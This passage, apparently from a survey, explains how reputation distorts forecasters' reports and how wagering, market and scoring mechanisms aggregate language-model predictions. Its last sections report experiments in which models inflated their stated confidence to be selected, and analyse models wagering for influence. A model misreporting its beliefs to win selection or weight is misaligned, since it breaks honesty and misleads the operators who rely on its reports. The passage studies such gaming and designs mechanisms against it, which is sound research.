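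In the only stable outcome, every advisor says the same thing whatever she saw, so the judge learns nothing about the event or the advisor, and every reputation stays at 0.5. The judge's forecast has an expected squared error of 0.16, the same as with no advisor. With honest reports, the error would be 0.132.

In this example, the judge could restore honesty by paying a monetary bonus for reporting the unlikely outcome. The bonus would have to be worth between 0.095 and 0.564 of reputation to the advisor. If it were worth more, advisors with the likely signal would start to lie.

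Honesty is not assured even within the range where it is possible, because the advisors and judge can also settle into the uninformative pattern. When signals can take any value instead of only two, full honesty almost never holds, because advisors can then misreport slightly, and for nearly every prior some advisor gains by doing so.

### Shading a numerical forecast

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, work this out for forecasts of a quantity such as economic growth. Suppose public information points to growth of 2% and a forecaster has an equally precise private estimate of 4%. Her honest forecast is 3%. If the market took this forecast as honest, it would infer her private estimate of 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she would look more accurate if the market thought her private estimate had been 3%. She therefore forecasts 2.5%, which would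 be her honest forecast if her private estimate were 3%.

The market again learns to expect this. In one equilibrium, the forecaster can convey only whether her private estimate is above or below 2%, which the market interprets as 2.56% or 1.44% respectively. These forecasts are unbiased, but their mean squared error is 0.68, compared with 0.50 if she reported honestly.

If the market committed to judging a forecaster by the size of her errors, she would report her honest forecast of 3%. The scoring rules behind formula-based weights are commitments of this kind. But the judge has a reason to abandon the commitment afterwards. If growth turns out to be exactly 3%, the honest forecast was perfect, but the private estimate behind it was off by one percentage point. A judge who wants to know how good the forecaster's information is will care about the private estimate, and a forecaster who foresees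 this will distort her report.

### Copying an earlier advisor

The same concern for reputation can make advisors copy each other. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, used it to explain why managers imitate other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In the model, as Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) describe it in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, two managers decide in turn on the same investment, and neither knows whether she is able. Able managers see the same signal, which may mislead them both, while unable managers see independent noise. Disagreement therefore suggests that at least one manager is unable. If the second manager copies the first and both turn out to be wrong, their employers may conclude that both are able but were unlucky. The second manager therefore copies the first, whatever her own signal.

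Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able managers to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that this is true only in a special case. In the earlier example, half the advisors are able, so honesty requires a prior between 0.25 and 0.75. If the two outcomes start with equal odds and the first advisor honestly names one of them, its probability rises to exactly 0.75, the upper limit, so the second advisor is indifferent between honesty and copying. Shared mistakes then make copying the better choice. But if that outcome had started at 0.6, the first report would have raised it to 0.82, and the second advisor would copy even if all signals were independent.

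Withholding advisors' reports from their rivals also prevents this copying, but it does not remove the incentive to report close to the prior, which affects even a single advisor. Rivalry does not remove that incentive either. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that caring about reputation relative to rivals does not change what advisors report if they report simultaneously and have independent signals. Their result does not cover a prize for whichever advisor looks most able, which would bring back the incentives of a contest.

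Copying can be honest. In the example that starts at 0.6, a second advisor whose signal contradicts the first report still gives the first advisor's outcome a probability of 0.6. She agrees with the first advisor about which outcome is likelier, but the judge doesn't learn about her contrary signal. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe how investors who care only about profit can herd in this way, each sensibly deferring to earlier investors. If each investor's signal is right 55% of the time, the herd settles on the wrong choice 43% of the time, only slightly better than the 45% error rate of an investor acting alone.

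### When boldness looks able

The models so far assume that advisors don't know how able they are. If they do know, the pressure to stay close to the public expectation can reverse. Able forecasters trust their private estimates more, so their honest forecasts lie further from the public expectation. A forecaster who wants to look able then has a reason to move her forecast even further away. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove this for a market that treats forecasts as honest statements of belief. If the market treats them as statements of the private signal, the pressure is still towards the public expectation, though in some of their examples it is weaker for abler forecasters.

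Suppose, in the two-outcome example, that advisors know their own ability, that able advisors' signals are right 90% of the time, and that unable advisors' signals are still coin tosses. In equilibrium, able advisors report their signals. Unable advisors know only that one outcome has a probability of 0.8, but they name the other about 19% of the time. They do so because unable advisors name the unlikely outcome less often than able ones, which makes naming it a sign of ability. An advisor who names it and is wrong keeps a reputation of 0.35, while one who names the likely outcome and is wrong keeps only 0.11.

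Advisors who know their ability convey some information even at a prior of 0.8, unlike those who do not. But the judge cannot correct for a bias in one direction, because a report of the unlikely outcome may come from an able advisor with good evidence or from an unable one who is bluffing.

The theory therefore suggests that newcomers will stay close to the consensus and that experienced forecasters, who have had time to learn how good they are, will be bolder. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite three studies consistent with this. Lamont found that older economic forecasters deviate more from the consensus, Chevalier and Ellison found that older mutual fund managers invest more boldly, and Hong and colleagues attributed older stock analysts' lower accuracy to their publishing earlier. Job security could explain the same pattern, since an established forecaster has less to fear from one visible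 mistake.

### What professional forecasters do

Even honest forecasts vary less than outcomes do, because forecasters cannot foresee everything that affects outcomes. In the growth example, the variance of growth is 1, while the variance of honest forecasts is 0.5. So the lower variance of forecasts does not by itself show herding, although the press often takes it as a sign of it.

A better test is whether forecasts correlate with their errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome. An honest forecaster has already used everything she knows, so a high forecast should be no more likely than a low one to prove too high. If she exaggerates, her high forecasts will tend to be too high and her low ones too low, which produces a positive correlation. If she shades towards the consensus, the correlation is negative. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, work by Zitzewitz and by Bernhardt and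 colleagues found a strong positive correlation, which suggests that forecasters exaggerate.

Later studies of economists suggest the same. *Forecaster Misbehavior* (Broer and Kohlhas) found that individual forecasts of American output and inflation react too strongly to both private and public information. It considers two explanations, a deliberate effort to stand out and overconfidence. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) reports evidence that strategic incentives bias surveys of professional forecasters. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce) found signs that independent forecasters in the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists make more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. Independents may have more to gain from publicity, or they may use different models.

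These results are evidence against the idea that reputation mainly pushes professionals towards the consensus. They do not show that reputation causes the exaggeration, since forecasters who are overconfident or competing in a contest would also exaggerate. A positive correlation also would not rule out the equilibrium in which forecasters blur their information, because some may blur while others exaggerate. To detect blurring directly, a researcher would need to see the private information that forecasters left out.

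Data on disagreement are no easier to interpret. Ottaviani and Sørensen examined *Business Week*'s annual growth forecasts for 1972 to 2004. When the error of the average forecast was one percentage point larger, the standard deviation of individual forecasts was 0.105 points larger, with a standard error of 0.058, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Honest forecasters would produce this pattern, because they rely more on private information when public information is poor. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that clustering is equally ambiguous, because investors who react separately to the same news look much like investors who copy each other.

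According to industry experts cited in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (2018), forecasters often answer anonymous surveys with the forecasts they have already prepared for publication. Deb, Pai and Said take this as a sign that strategic forecasters predict truthfully. It could equally mean that the anonymous answers contain whatever distortion the published forecasts do, even though a forecaster whom nobody can identify has no reputation to protect.

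*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, reports a laboratory experiment that varied how uncertain the outcome was and what evaluators believed about reporters' honesty. Reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators expected them to be truthful. Both results agree with the two-outcome example, where advisors stop reporting honestly if the prior strongly favours one outcome, and a suspicious judge strengthens the incentive to lie. Some behaviour in the experiment departed from the theory, however.

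### Hiring on one well-timed prediction

Deb and colleagues ask which test a judge should choose for a forecaster. In their example, a politician watches a pollster through one election and then decides whether to hire him for the next. The pollster wants the job whether he is good or bad at forecasting. He privately receives a series of signals about who will win, and these are more accurate if he is good.

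If the politician could see the pollster's signals herself, she would judge him by how many were right and how well they agreed with each other, because accurate signals tend to agree. But a pollster can fake consistency by repeating himself. Deb and colleagues prove that, under the best rule without randomness, the politician asks for a single prediction of the winner, at a well-chosen date, and hires the pollster if it is right.

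The proof begins with the last report that can affect the decision. If a report would get the pollster hired whoever won, he would always make it. He would never make one that would get him rejected whoever won. That leaves two useful reports, one that gets him hired only if candidate A wins and one that gets him hired only if B wins. Choosing between them amounts to predicting the winner, so he does best to name the candidate he thinks is more likely to win.

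The date matters because bad pollsters become almost as accurate as good ones as signals accumulate. Suppose each signal is right 80% of the time for a good pollster and 60% for a bad one. The two candidates are equally likely to win at the outset, and each pollster predicts a win for the candidate favoured by most of his signals.

| Signals seen | Good pollster right | Bad pollster right | Gap in percentage points |
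|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.8% | 24.8 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 68.3% | 26.0 |
| 7 | 96.7% | 71.0% | 25.6 |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 84.6% | 15.3 |

The politician should ask the pollster for a report after five signals and ignore anything he says later. A stricter test, in which she asks for a report after each of the five signals and hires any pollster with at least four right, would do worse. With honest reports, it would hire 74% of good pollsters and 34% of bad ones, a gap of 40 points. But a strategic pollster would name A first and B second, whatever he had seen, then wait for his third signal before choosing which name to give in his last three reports. The test would then be equivalent to a single prediction after three signals, and the gap would fall to 24.8 points.

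The politician doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance. If she ignores every report but one, the pollster has no reason to put information in the others, so she is right to ignore them. A correct prediction also raises her estimate of his ability, so she is willing to hire him when he makes one. This avoids the problem of the judge who promises to score errors and then wants to consider what caused them.

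Some randomness can improve the test slightly. With three signals, the politician could let the pollster choose whether to predict after the second or the third. A correct prediction would guarantee him employment if made after the second signal and give him an 83% chance of it if made after the third. A pollster whose first two signals agree predicts at once. If they conflict, a good pollster gains by waiting, while a bad one is indifferent. The gap rises from 24.8 to 25.3 points. Deb and colleagues prove that randomness always helps when there are enough signals, but they do not find the best random rule in those cases.

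Their main result holds for almost any kind of signal and for pollsters who do not know their own ability, but it requires an event with only two outcomes. It also does not guarantee that the test will be informative. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.8, every advisor who does not know her ability would name the more likely outcome, so her prediction would reveal nothing about her ability. A judge should therefore test advisors on events whose two outcomes seem about equally likely beforehand.

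Even the best single prediction is a weak test. If half of all pollsters are good, 58% of those who pass after five signals are good. Repeating the test on unrelated events would help much more than refining it. If the politician used 20 events and hired anyone who was right on at least 17, she would hire 97% of good pollsters and 8% of bad ones. A correct prediction could never count against a pollster, so he would still name the likelier winner each time. She would learn which candidate he favoured in each race, but she would need a proper scoring rule to elicit how confident he was.

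## Language models that bet on their own predictions

Weighting an advisor by its track record gives it the same weight on every question, although a language model may be much better on some questions than on others. For example, one of four models may have just read a document that contains the answer, and the aggregator could not detect this. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) describes a method called WALLA, in which every model reports a prediction and a wager for each question, and the wagers serve as the weights in the combined forecast. A model that risked nothing by wagering might claim as much weight as possible, so the payout rule has to penalize undeserved wagers.

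### Two faults in the older rule

The weighted-score wagering mechanism, the rule behind WSU, works badly when advisors choose their own stakes. *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) points out that an advisor's expected gain or loss grows with its wager. An advisor that expects to beat the average therefore wagers as much as it can, and one that expects to fall short wagers nothing. If an aggregator used these wagers as weights, they would not show whether an advisor's expected advantage was tiny or large.

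The older rule also makes honest reporting the best strategy only if advisors don't revise their beliefs in response to each other's. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) defends this assumption as a fair approximation for people, who often "agree to disagree". The approximation is worse for a model that knows a rival may have better information.

Under the older rule, an advisor's score is weighted by R/(w + R), where w is its own wager and R is the total its rivals wager. Suppose an advisor wagers 1 and thinks an event has a 0.5 probability. Its rivals know more, and will wager 3 in total if the event is going to happen and 1 if it is not. The advisor's score has a weight of 0.75 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so it does best by reporting 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the rivals wagered ten times as much, its best report would be 0.516. Lambert and colleagues find that the bias disappears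 as each advisor's share of the total wager shrinks, but a panel of four models is too small for the bias to disappear.

### How WALLA pays

In WALLA, a model's net payout is

w × (s − b − c·w)

Here w is the model's wager and s is its Brier score. The baseline b depends only on the other models' predictions and wagers, and c is a positive constant that the operator sets.

Honest prediction is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. A model's prediction affects only s, and the factor that multiplies s is the same whatever the outcome, as under WSU. A model with a positive wager therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating its belief. This holds whatever the rivals know, and a model that learns from their reports does best by stating its updated belief. The proof assumes that rivals do not adjust their reports in response to the model's prediction.

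The best wager follows from a second calculation. Let A be the model's expected advantage, the expected value of s − b. Its expected payout is wA − cw², which rises with the wager at the rate A − 2cw. This reaches zero at

w = A / (2c)

If A is negative, any wager lowers the expected payout, so the best wager is zero. An honest prediction makes A as large as possible, so the best strategy is to predict honestly, then wager A/(2c) if A is positive and nothing otherwise.

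Suppose a model assigns an event a probability of 0.8, and its only rival reports 0.5. If the model honestly reports 0.8, its expected score is 0.84. The rival will score 0.75 whatever happens, so the model's expected advantage is 0.09. With c = 0.5, the best wager is also 0.09, and the expected payout is 0.0041. If the model reported 0.9 instead, its expected advantage would fall to 0.08 and its expected payout to 0.0032, even if it adjusted its wager.

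If the rival firmly believes the probability is 0.5, it expects the other model to score only 0.66. It therefore also expects an advantage of 0.09 and wagers the same amount, making the combined forecast the plain average, 0.65. Two models that know each other's predictions and stick to their own beliefs will always wager equally, because each expects an advantage equal to the squared gap between the predictions. For wagers to reflect ability, models have to use past payouts to learn when they tend to be right.

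### Two ways to set the baseline

Luo and colleagues propose two baselines. WALLA I uses the average score of the other models, weighted by their wagers. WALLA II averages their predictions and then scores the result.

The difference matters because of arbitrage, a profit a participant can make whatever the outcome. Chen, Devanur and colleagues showed in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that the older rule allows it, and so does WALLA I. If two models with equal wagers report 0.2 and 0.8, their average score is 0.66 either way. A third model that reports 0.5 scores 0.75, so with a wager of 0.09 it earns 0.0041 for certain, even if it knows nothing about the question. WALLA II would compare the third model with a forecast of 0.5, which removes the profit.

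The tradeoff is that WALLA II lacks normality, the property that a model never gains when a rival's prediction moves closer to the model's own belief. Suppose a model believes the probability of an event is 0.5, one rival reports 1, and another reports 0 with twice the wager. The rivals' average, weighted by wager, is 0.33, and the model's expected advantage is 0.028. If the first rival switches to 0.5, the average falls to 0.17 and the advantage rises to 0.111, because the first rival's error no longer offsets the second's. Under WALLA II, a model could therefore gain by sharing its information with a competitor.

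Under both versions, payouts may not sum to zero, so the operator may have to cover a deficit. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the deficit on one question is at most 1/(4c), or 0.5 when c = 0.5, however many models take part and however much they wager. In the two-model example, the operator instead makes a profit of 0.0081, because the term c·w² works as a tax on wagers. Doubling c would halve the maximum deficit, but it would also halve every model's best wager.

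### Learning how much to wager

The experiments used four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are general-purpose models, while Aloe and BioMistral specialise in medicine. Luo and colleagues froze all four and trained a small network for each to compute a wager from the model's hidden state, the internal numbers behind its answer. Each network can learn from its own payouts without seeing the other models' predictions. Dividing the payout by the wager and adding c·w gives the model's actual advantage.

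The training target was the wager that would have been best in hindsight, which is zero whenever the model did worse than the baseline. This target is too high on average because it counts wins in full and ignores the size of losses. In the earlier example, suppose the true probability is 0.8. The better model beats its rival by 0.21 in 80% of cases and loses by 0.39 in the rest, so its average target is 0.168, although its best wager is 0.09. The rival's average target is 0.078, although it should wager nothing. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this training pushes wagers towards zero less strongly than the payouts would, and see this as a way to keep models participating.

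It may also explain why models lost money. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, all four lost an average of 0.003 to 0.007 per question, although two of these losses were within the margin of error. In theory no model should expect to lose, since it can always wager zero. A company that ran its own model in such a system might reduce its wagers or withdraw.

### Results on five datasets

In one set of tests, the researchers gave copies of the same model different information and asked them yes-or-no questions from PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. Aloe answered 87.6% correctly when it could read the relevant abstract and 63.1% when it could not. When only one of eight copies of Aloe received the abstract, WALLA I was right 87.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a plain average. A central router that could read the abstract reached 87.5%.

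BayesX, a synthetic forecasting dataset, is designed so that evidence makes a model less confident. Each event starts with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and the evidence moves the correct forecast towards 0.5. With four copies of Gemma 2, one of them informed, confidence-weighted forecasts were off by an average of 44 percentage points. The plain average was off by 33 points and WALLA I by 9. WALLA gave the informed copy the largest weight every time, but with twelve copies its error rose to 24 points because the uninformed copies' small wagers added up. A central network that received every copy's hidden state was off by only 8 points.

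The other tests combined all four models. MedMCQA contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and the wager networks tested on it were trained on MMLU. In both PubMedQA tests, one randomly chosen model received the relevant abstract. In the second test, another model received an irrelevant abstract. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

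| Method | MedMCQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | PubMedQA, relevant abstract | PubMedQA, plus irrelevant abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 76.5 | 85.2 | 87.4 | 76.5 | 74.6 |
| Weights from the model's confidence | 74.4 | 86.6 | 89.2 | 77.3 | 71.4 |
| Weights from how predictable the model finds the input | 79.0 | 84.9 | 86.3 | 83.6 | 77.0 |
| Best of three central routers | 81.7 | 86.9 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 77.9 |
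| Central network that sees all hidden states | 82.7 | 87.1 | 90.4 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| WALLA I | 81.2 | 86.8 | 89.9 | 82.1 | 81.2 |
| WALLA I, models recalibrated first | 82.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 86.2 | 87.2 |

Without recalibration, WALLA I came within about three points of the central network on every test, even though the aggregator saw only predictions and wagers. On MedMCQA, WALLA I was more accurate than the best single model, Aloe, which scored 79.8%. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, an operator who knew that Gemma 2 was the strongest model would have done slightly better by using it alone.

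WALLA's combined forecasts were less well calibrated than the central network's. On MedMCQA, confidence and accuracy differed by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the central network. Combining predictions with a geometric average reduced the gap to 2.1. Recalibrating the models before combining their predictions improved accuracy but widened the gap to 10.6, probably because an average of well-calibrated forecasts tends to be too cautious. Still, payouts reward each model for recalibrating. Recalibrating only Gemma 2 reduced its average loss on MedMCQA from 0.0093 to 0.0045 per question.

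The researchers also measured how well the wagers ranked the models on each question, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. WALLA I scored 0.24 on MedMCQA and 0.45 on MMLU, while confidence-based weights scored 0.44 and 0.63. This comparison favours confidence, because when every model is right, the most confident one has the best Brier score. On questions that at least one model got wrong, WALLA I scored higher than confidence-based weights, with 0.29 against 0.20 on MedMCQA and 0.32 against 0.28 on MMLU.

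The predictions in these experiments came directly from the frozen models, and only the wagers could respond to payouts, so the experiments, like the NFL test of WSU, do not test honesty. To test the honesty guarantee, researchers would have to train the predictions as well, under WALLA and separately under a manipulable rule, and measure how far each set of predictions moved from the original model's.

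### If a model wants the weight itself

WALLA's proofs assume that a model is rewarded only through its payout. A model that is also rewarded for influence benefits from wagering in a second way, because its wager gives it weight in the combined forecast. If complete control of that forecast is worth v to the model, its wager adds v × w/(w + R) to its reward, on top of the payout. Its prediction does not affect its weight on that question, so honesty is still best for any given wager, but the best wager changes.

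If the model with an advantage of 0.09 faces a rival that wagers 0.09, a v of 0.1 raises the model's best wager from 0.09 to 0.20 and its share of the weight from 50% to 69%. A model that expected to score 0.09 *worse* than the rival would wager 0.12, when it would otherwise wager nothing, and take 57% of the weight. It would lose about 0.018 per question in payouts, but the influence would be worth more to it than that loss. The aggregator would get honest predictions but give them the wrong weights.

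Raising c, the tax on wagers, would make this worse because it shrinks the payouts models can earn from well-judged wagers, so a fixed desire for influence matters more. Lowering c reduces the distortion but increases the operator's maximum deficit.

Honest prediction also fails if a model's incentives depend on the level of the combined forecast, for example because its owner profits when the forecast is high. It can also fail if the operator keeps only the models with the highest total payouts, because a model that is behind then has a reason to gamble.

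### Markets in which wealth is influence

In a prediction market, unlike in WALLA, past winnings increase a trader's weight on the next question, because a trader with more money can bet more and move the price further. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses such a market as a learning rule. The traders are Kelly bettors, who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. If a contract pays 1 when an event happens and costs q, a Kelly bettor who believes the probability is p, with p above q, stakes a fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of her wealth. If p is below q, she bets against the event in the same way.

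When every trader follows this rule, the price that balances the bets is the average belief weighted by wealth. Two traders with equal wealth and beliefs of 0.8 and 0.5 produce a price of 0.65. If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by p/q, so the first trader holds 62% of the total. If it does not, the factor is (1 − p)/(1 − q), and the first trader holds 29%. These changes in wealth shares follow Bayes' rule, so the market performs Bayesian averaging without a central aggregator.

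The market's total log loss therefore exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the trader's initial share of the wealth. With ten traders who start with equal wealth, the limit is about 2.3, however many events they bet on. This holds because a trader's final wealth equals w × exp(market's loss − trader's loss), which cannot exceed the total wealth of 1.

As with advisors under Bayesian averaging, the result depends on whether traders value their wealth or its logarithm. A trader who believes 0.8 at a price of 0.65 raises her expected wealth by 10% with the Kelly bet and by 23% if she stakes everything. After staking everything ten times, she would have an 11% chance of having money left, and the price would probably stop reflecting her information. An operator could prevent this by having a program place Kelly bets based on each model's reported belief, but a model that maximizes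 expected wealth would then exaggerate its report. The analysis also assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which is unrealistic for a market of four models.

Many gamblers bet only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a full Kelly bet by someone whose belief is λp + (1 − λ)q, where p is the gambler's own belief and q is the market price. Each trader's weight in the market price is then her wealth multiplied by λ, so her choice of λ states how much she trusts her own belief, much like a wager in WALLA. Most people should probably choose a low λ, since the plain average of the forecasts in an online contest called ProbabilitySports beat 99.7% of participants.

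Moving wealth between traders helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) let ten copies of Llama 3.1 bet on 50 questions and carry their winnings forward. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.40, which would make ten different models equivalent to about 2.2.

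### Designing the market as well as the traders

Chen, Peng and colleagues (*The Market Is the Reward*, 2026) argue that researchers should design the markets AI traders use instead of treating those markets as fixed, because the payoff rule is also the reward the traders learn from. They illustrate this with a simulated market on whether datasets will be released by a given date. The market's sponsor has a fixed budget for gathering evidence, supporting trading and checking outcomes. They score each design by how much prices improve on the initial forecasts, with a penalty for contracts that settle wrongly.

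Tuning all the market's functions together, instead of each for its own goal, raised this score from 2.62 to 4.69 and helped in 37 of 40 simulated worlds. The gain came from batch clearing, which collects orders and executes them together at one price. With continuous trading, where fast agents act first, the score was 2.53. Batch clearing made no difference when the market had no slow traders. The researchers had expected the gain to come from coordinating how evidence is gathered with how outcomes are checked. They predicted that this coordination would help more as evidence became more useful for settling contracts, but it helped less.

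How the sponsor paid for information also affected the results. When it paid an information-gathering agent for each report, the agent reposted old news, and the number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per world. Chen and colleagues say this result is largely built into the simulation. In six further worlds, two Claude models read the news on behalf of traders. When the sponsor paid only for new evidence, traders represented by Sonnet, the stronger model, earned 12.5 more per episode than those represented by Haiku. When it paid per report, the difference was 2.9, within the margin of error.

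The Claude models did not learn from these payoffs. They stated their probabilities once, under neutral instructions, and the simulation reused those probabilities for every market design. The experiment therefore shows that traders with the same beliefs can earn different amounts under different rules, but not that payoff rules change what AI traders report. Chen and colleagues also did not compare their market with a non-market aggregator. They expect markets to be most useful when information is costly and its holders act strategically, and least useful when an operator can cheaply collect forecasts from cooperative models.

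## Agents selected by their stated confidence

WALLA penalizes, on average, a model that claims too much weight, but many systems of cooperating language models have no such penalty. In these systems, each agent states how confident it is in its own contribution, and a coordinator passes on only the contributions with the highest stated confidence. Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether language models exaggerate when their reports determine which of them are selected.

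In the main setting, six agents each find web documents for a query and report the probability that the documents are relevant. The platform uses the documents of the two agents that report the highest probabilities. Agents can't change their documents once reporting begins, so they can affect whether they are selected only through the probability they report. Each selected agent receives a benefit, which could represent exposure, credit or influence over the final answer.

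### Why a proper score fails at a cutoff

Suppose the platform also pays each agent a Brier score multiplied by a weight η. Overstating a belief by d lowers the expected payment by η·d². If the overstatement wins a place worth v to the agent, it pays whenever

v > η·d²

With v = 0.1 and η = 1, an agent gains from any overstatement of up to about 0.32 that takes it past the cutoff. For example, an agent that believes 0.60 and has to beat a rival's 0.70 can report 0.71. It loses 0.012 in expected score and gains 0.1.

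A larger η narrows this range but never eliminates it. An agent still gains by exaggerating if it is within 0.10 of the cutoff when η = 10, or within 0.03 when η = 100. Multiplicative weights has no such cutoff, which is one reason the distortions it causes are often small.

### What the models did unaided

The six agents were two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and they worked on 200 queries. Each model gave an initial confidence, which Zhou and colleagues treated as its belief. They then showed it the same documents and evidence again and asked for a final confidence under three conditions, collecting 1,200 reports in each. In the neutral condition, they only repeated the question. In the second, they told the model that its reward depended on being selected, and in the third, that it depended on both being selected and a Brier score.

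The table compares the results. The last column covers agents whose initial confidence was below the cutoff, normally four of the six.

| Condition | Change in confidence relative to neutral | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.185 | 0% |
| A place pays | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| A place pays, plus a Brier score | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

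The Brier score removed about two thirds of the inflation, but half of the agents that could gain a place by exaggerating still did so. In these experiments a place was worth 1 and η was also 1, so every overstatement that won a place raised the agent's total payoff, and an agent that calculated correctly would have exaggerated whenever that could win it a place. Many of the models were therefore more honest under the Brier score than their stated payoffs gave them reason to be, perhaps because they took the score as a request for accuracy and never compared the loss in score with the value of a place.

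The initial numbers were also unsteady. When agents in the neutral condition were asked again, with nothing at stake, their reports changed by 0.185 on average. The paper does not give the direction of these changes. If most were downwards, part of the measured inflation would be a return to the original number. The crossing rates are harder to explain this way, since no agent crossed the cutoff in the neutral condition.

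### Deducting the value of a place

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how to correct the incentives of an expert who has a stake in the decision that depends on her forecast. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the probability of rain and will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if that probability is above a threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so with a proper score alone, she has a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

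The mayor can remove this reason by paying the forecaster her score minus whatever the decision is worth to her. If she gains 0.1 when the ceremony moves to the hall, the mayor deducts 0.1 when it moves. Her total reward is then the score alone, which she maximises by stating her belief. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form. The forecaster does not need to know the threshold, because the mayor can promise in advance to deduct the value of whichever decision follows.

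Honest experts may still prefer to stay silent. If the mayor would probably have chosen the hall without a forecast, the forecaster can say nothing and keep the whole benefit. To be sure that the forecaster takes part, the mayor has to make an honest forecast worth at least as much to her as getting her favourite decision. A firm that runs its own agents can require an answer, but a marketplace of independent agents may have to pay for one.

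The mayor also has to know the forecaster's stake. Suppose he knows each of her possible benefits only to within a range of width 0.01, and always deducts the midpoint. Boutilier shows that she can then gain at most 0.01 by misreporting, so under the Brier score her report stays within 0.1 of her belief. Such a small misreport changes the decision only if her belief is close to the threshold, where the mayor loses little by choosing wrongly.

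For the six agents, the rule subtracts the assumed value of being selected from each selected agent's score. Zhou and colleagues call this compensated proper scoring.

### Charging for the displaced rival

Their own repair, the audited pivot scoring mechanism, keeps the deduction and the Brier score and adds two more items:

- an outcome credit, which pays a selected agent the value of its place to the platform if its contribution proves relevant
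- a pivot charge, which makes the agent pay for the reported value that the other agents lose through its presence

The charge comes from auction theory, where a winner pays an amount equal to the loss its win causes everyone else. Suppose a single place is worth 1 to the platform and 0.1 to the agent. The agent's actual confidence is 0.60, and its rival reports 0.70. If the agent reports 0.71, it takes the place and expects an outcome credit of 0.60 and a charge of 0.70. The table gives its expected reward under each rule, with η = 1.

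| Rule | Reports 0.60, no place | Reports 0.71, wins the place |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.760 | 0.848 |
| Benefit deducted | 0.760 | 0.748 |
| Audited pivot | 0.760 | 0.648 |

Both repairs make honesty the better choice, but the margin is 0.112 under the pivot mechanism and only 0.012 under the Brier score. Under the pivot mechanism, an agent profits from taking a place only if it believes it is more likely to be relevant than the rival it displaces. The loss from wrongly taking a place grows with the gap between their probabilities of being relevant, rather than with the square of that gap as under the Brier score. The pivot mechanism therefore adds the most protection near the cutoff, where the Brier score is weakest.

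When there were two places, the platform in the experiments valued the top one at 1 and the lower one at 0.63. The agent in the lower place pays 0.63 times the third-highest report, because the third agent would otherwise have had that place. The agent in the top place pays this amount plus 0.37 times the second-highest report, because it also keeps the second agent out of the top place.

The Brier score is needed alongside the charge and credit. The charge and credit alone reward the agent for bringing about the right selection, but every report that leads to that selection earns the same expected reward. In one simulated case, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could have reported anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without lowering its expected reward. With the Brier score added, only a report of 0.165 maximizes it.

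To award the credit and the score, the platform has to find out whether contributions were relevant, which may be expensive. It therefore audits each contribution with probability ε, set before the agents report, and divides the reward by ε. If it audits one contribution in ten, a score of 0.8 becomes a 10% chance of a reward of 8, so the average is still 0.8. Audits must include the agents that did not get a place. That is feasible for documents, whose relevance someone can judge later, but not for a plan that nobody carried out.

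### Results with a calculator and in simulation

The unaided experiment did not include either repair. Zhou and colleagues tested them by giving the models a tool that listed the expected reward for each permitted report. The tool did not mark the best report, and the models still chose which one to submit. The table gives the results for 200 queries.

| Rule | Distance from initial confidence | Crossed the cutoff | Same selection as initial confidences |
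|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Benefit deducted | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

The simpler repair, in which the platform only deducted the benefit, did better than the pivot mechanism on two of the three measures. The models picked a report with the highest listed reward 93.7% of the time under the simpler repair and 86.7% of the time under the pivot mechanism.

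The tool calculated expected rewards from the model's initial confidence, so under either repair, reporting that same confidence had the highest expected reward in the list. A model could therefore report honestly just by picking the largest entry. The experiment shows that models will follow a payoff table that favours honesty, but not that they would recognise an honest rule from its description.

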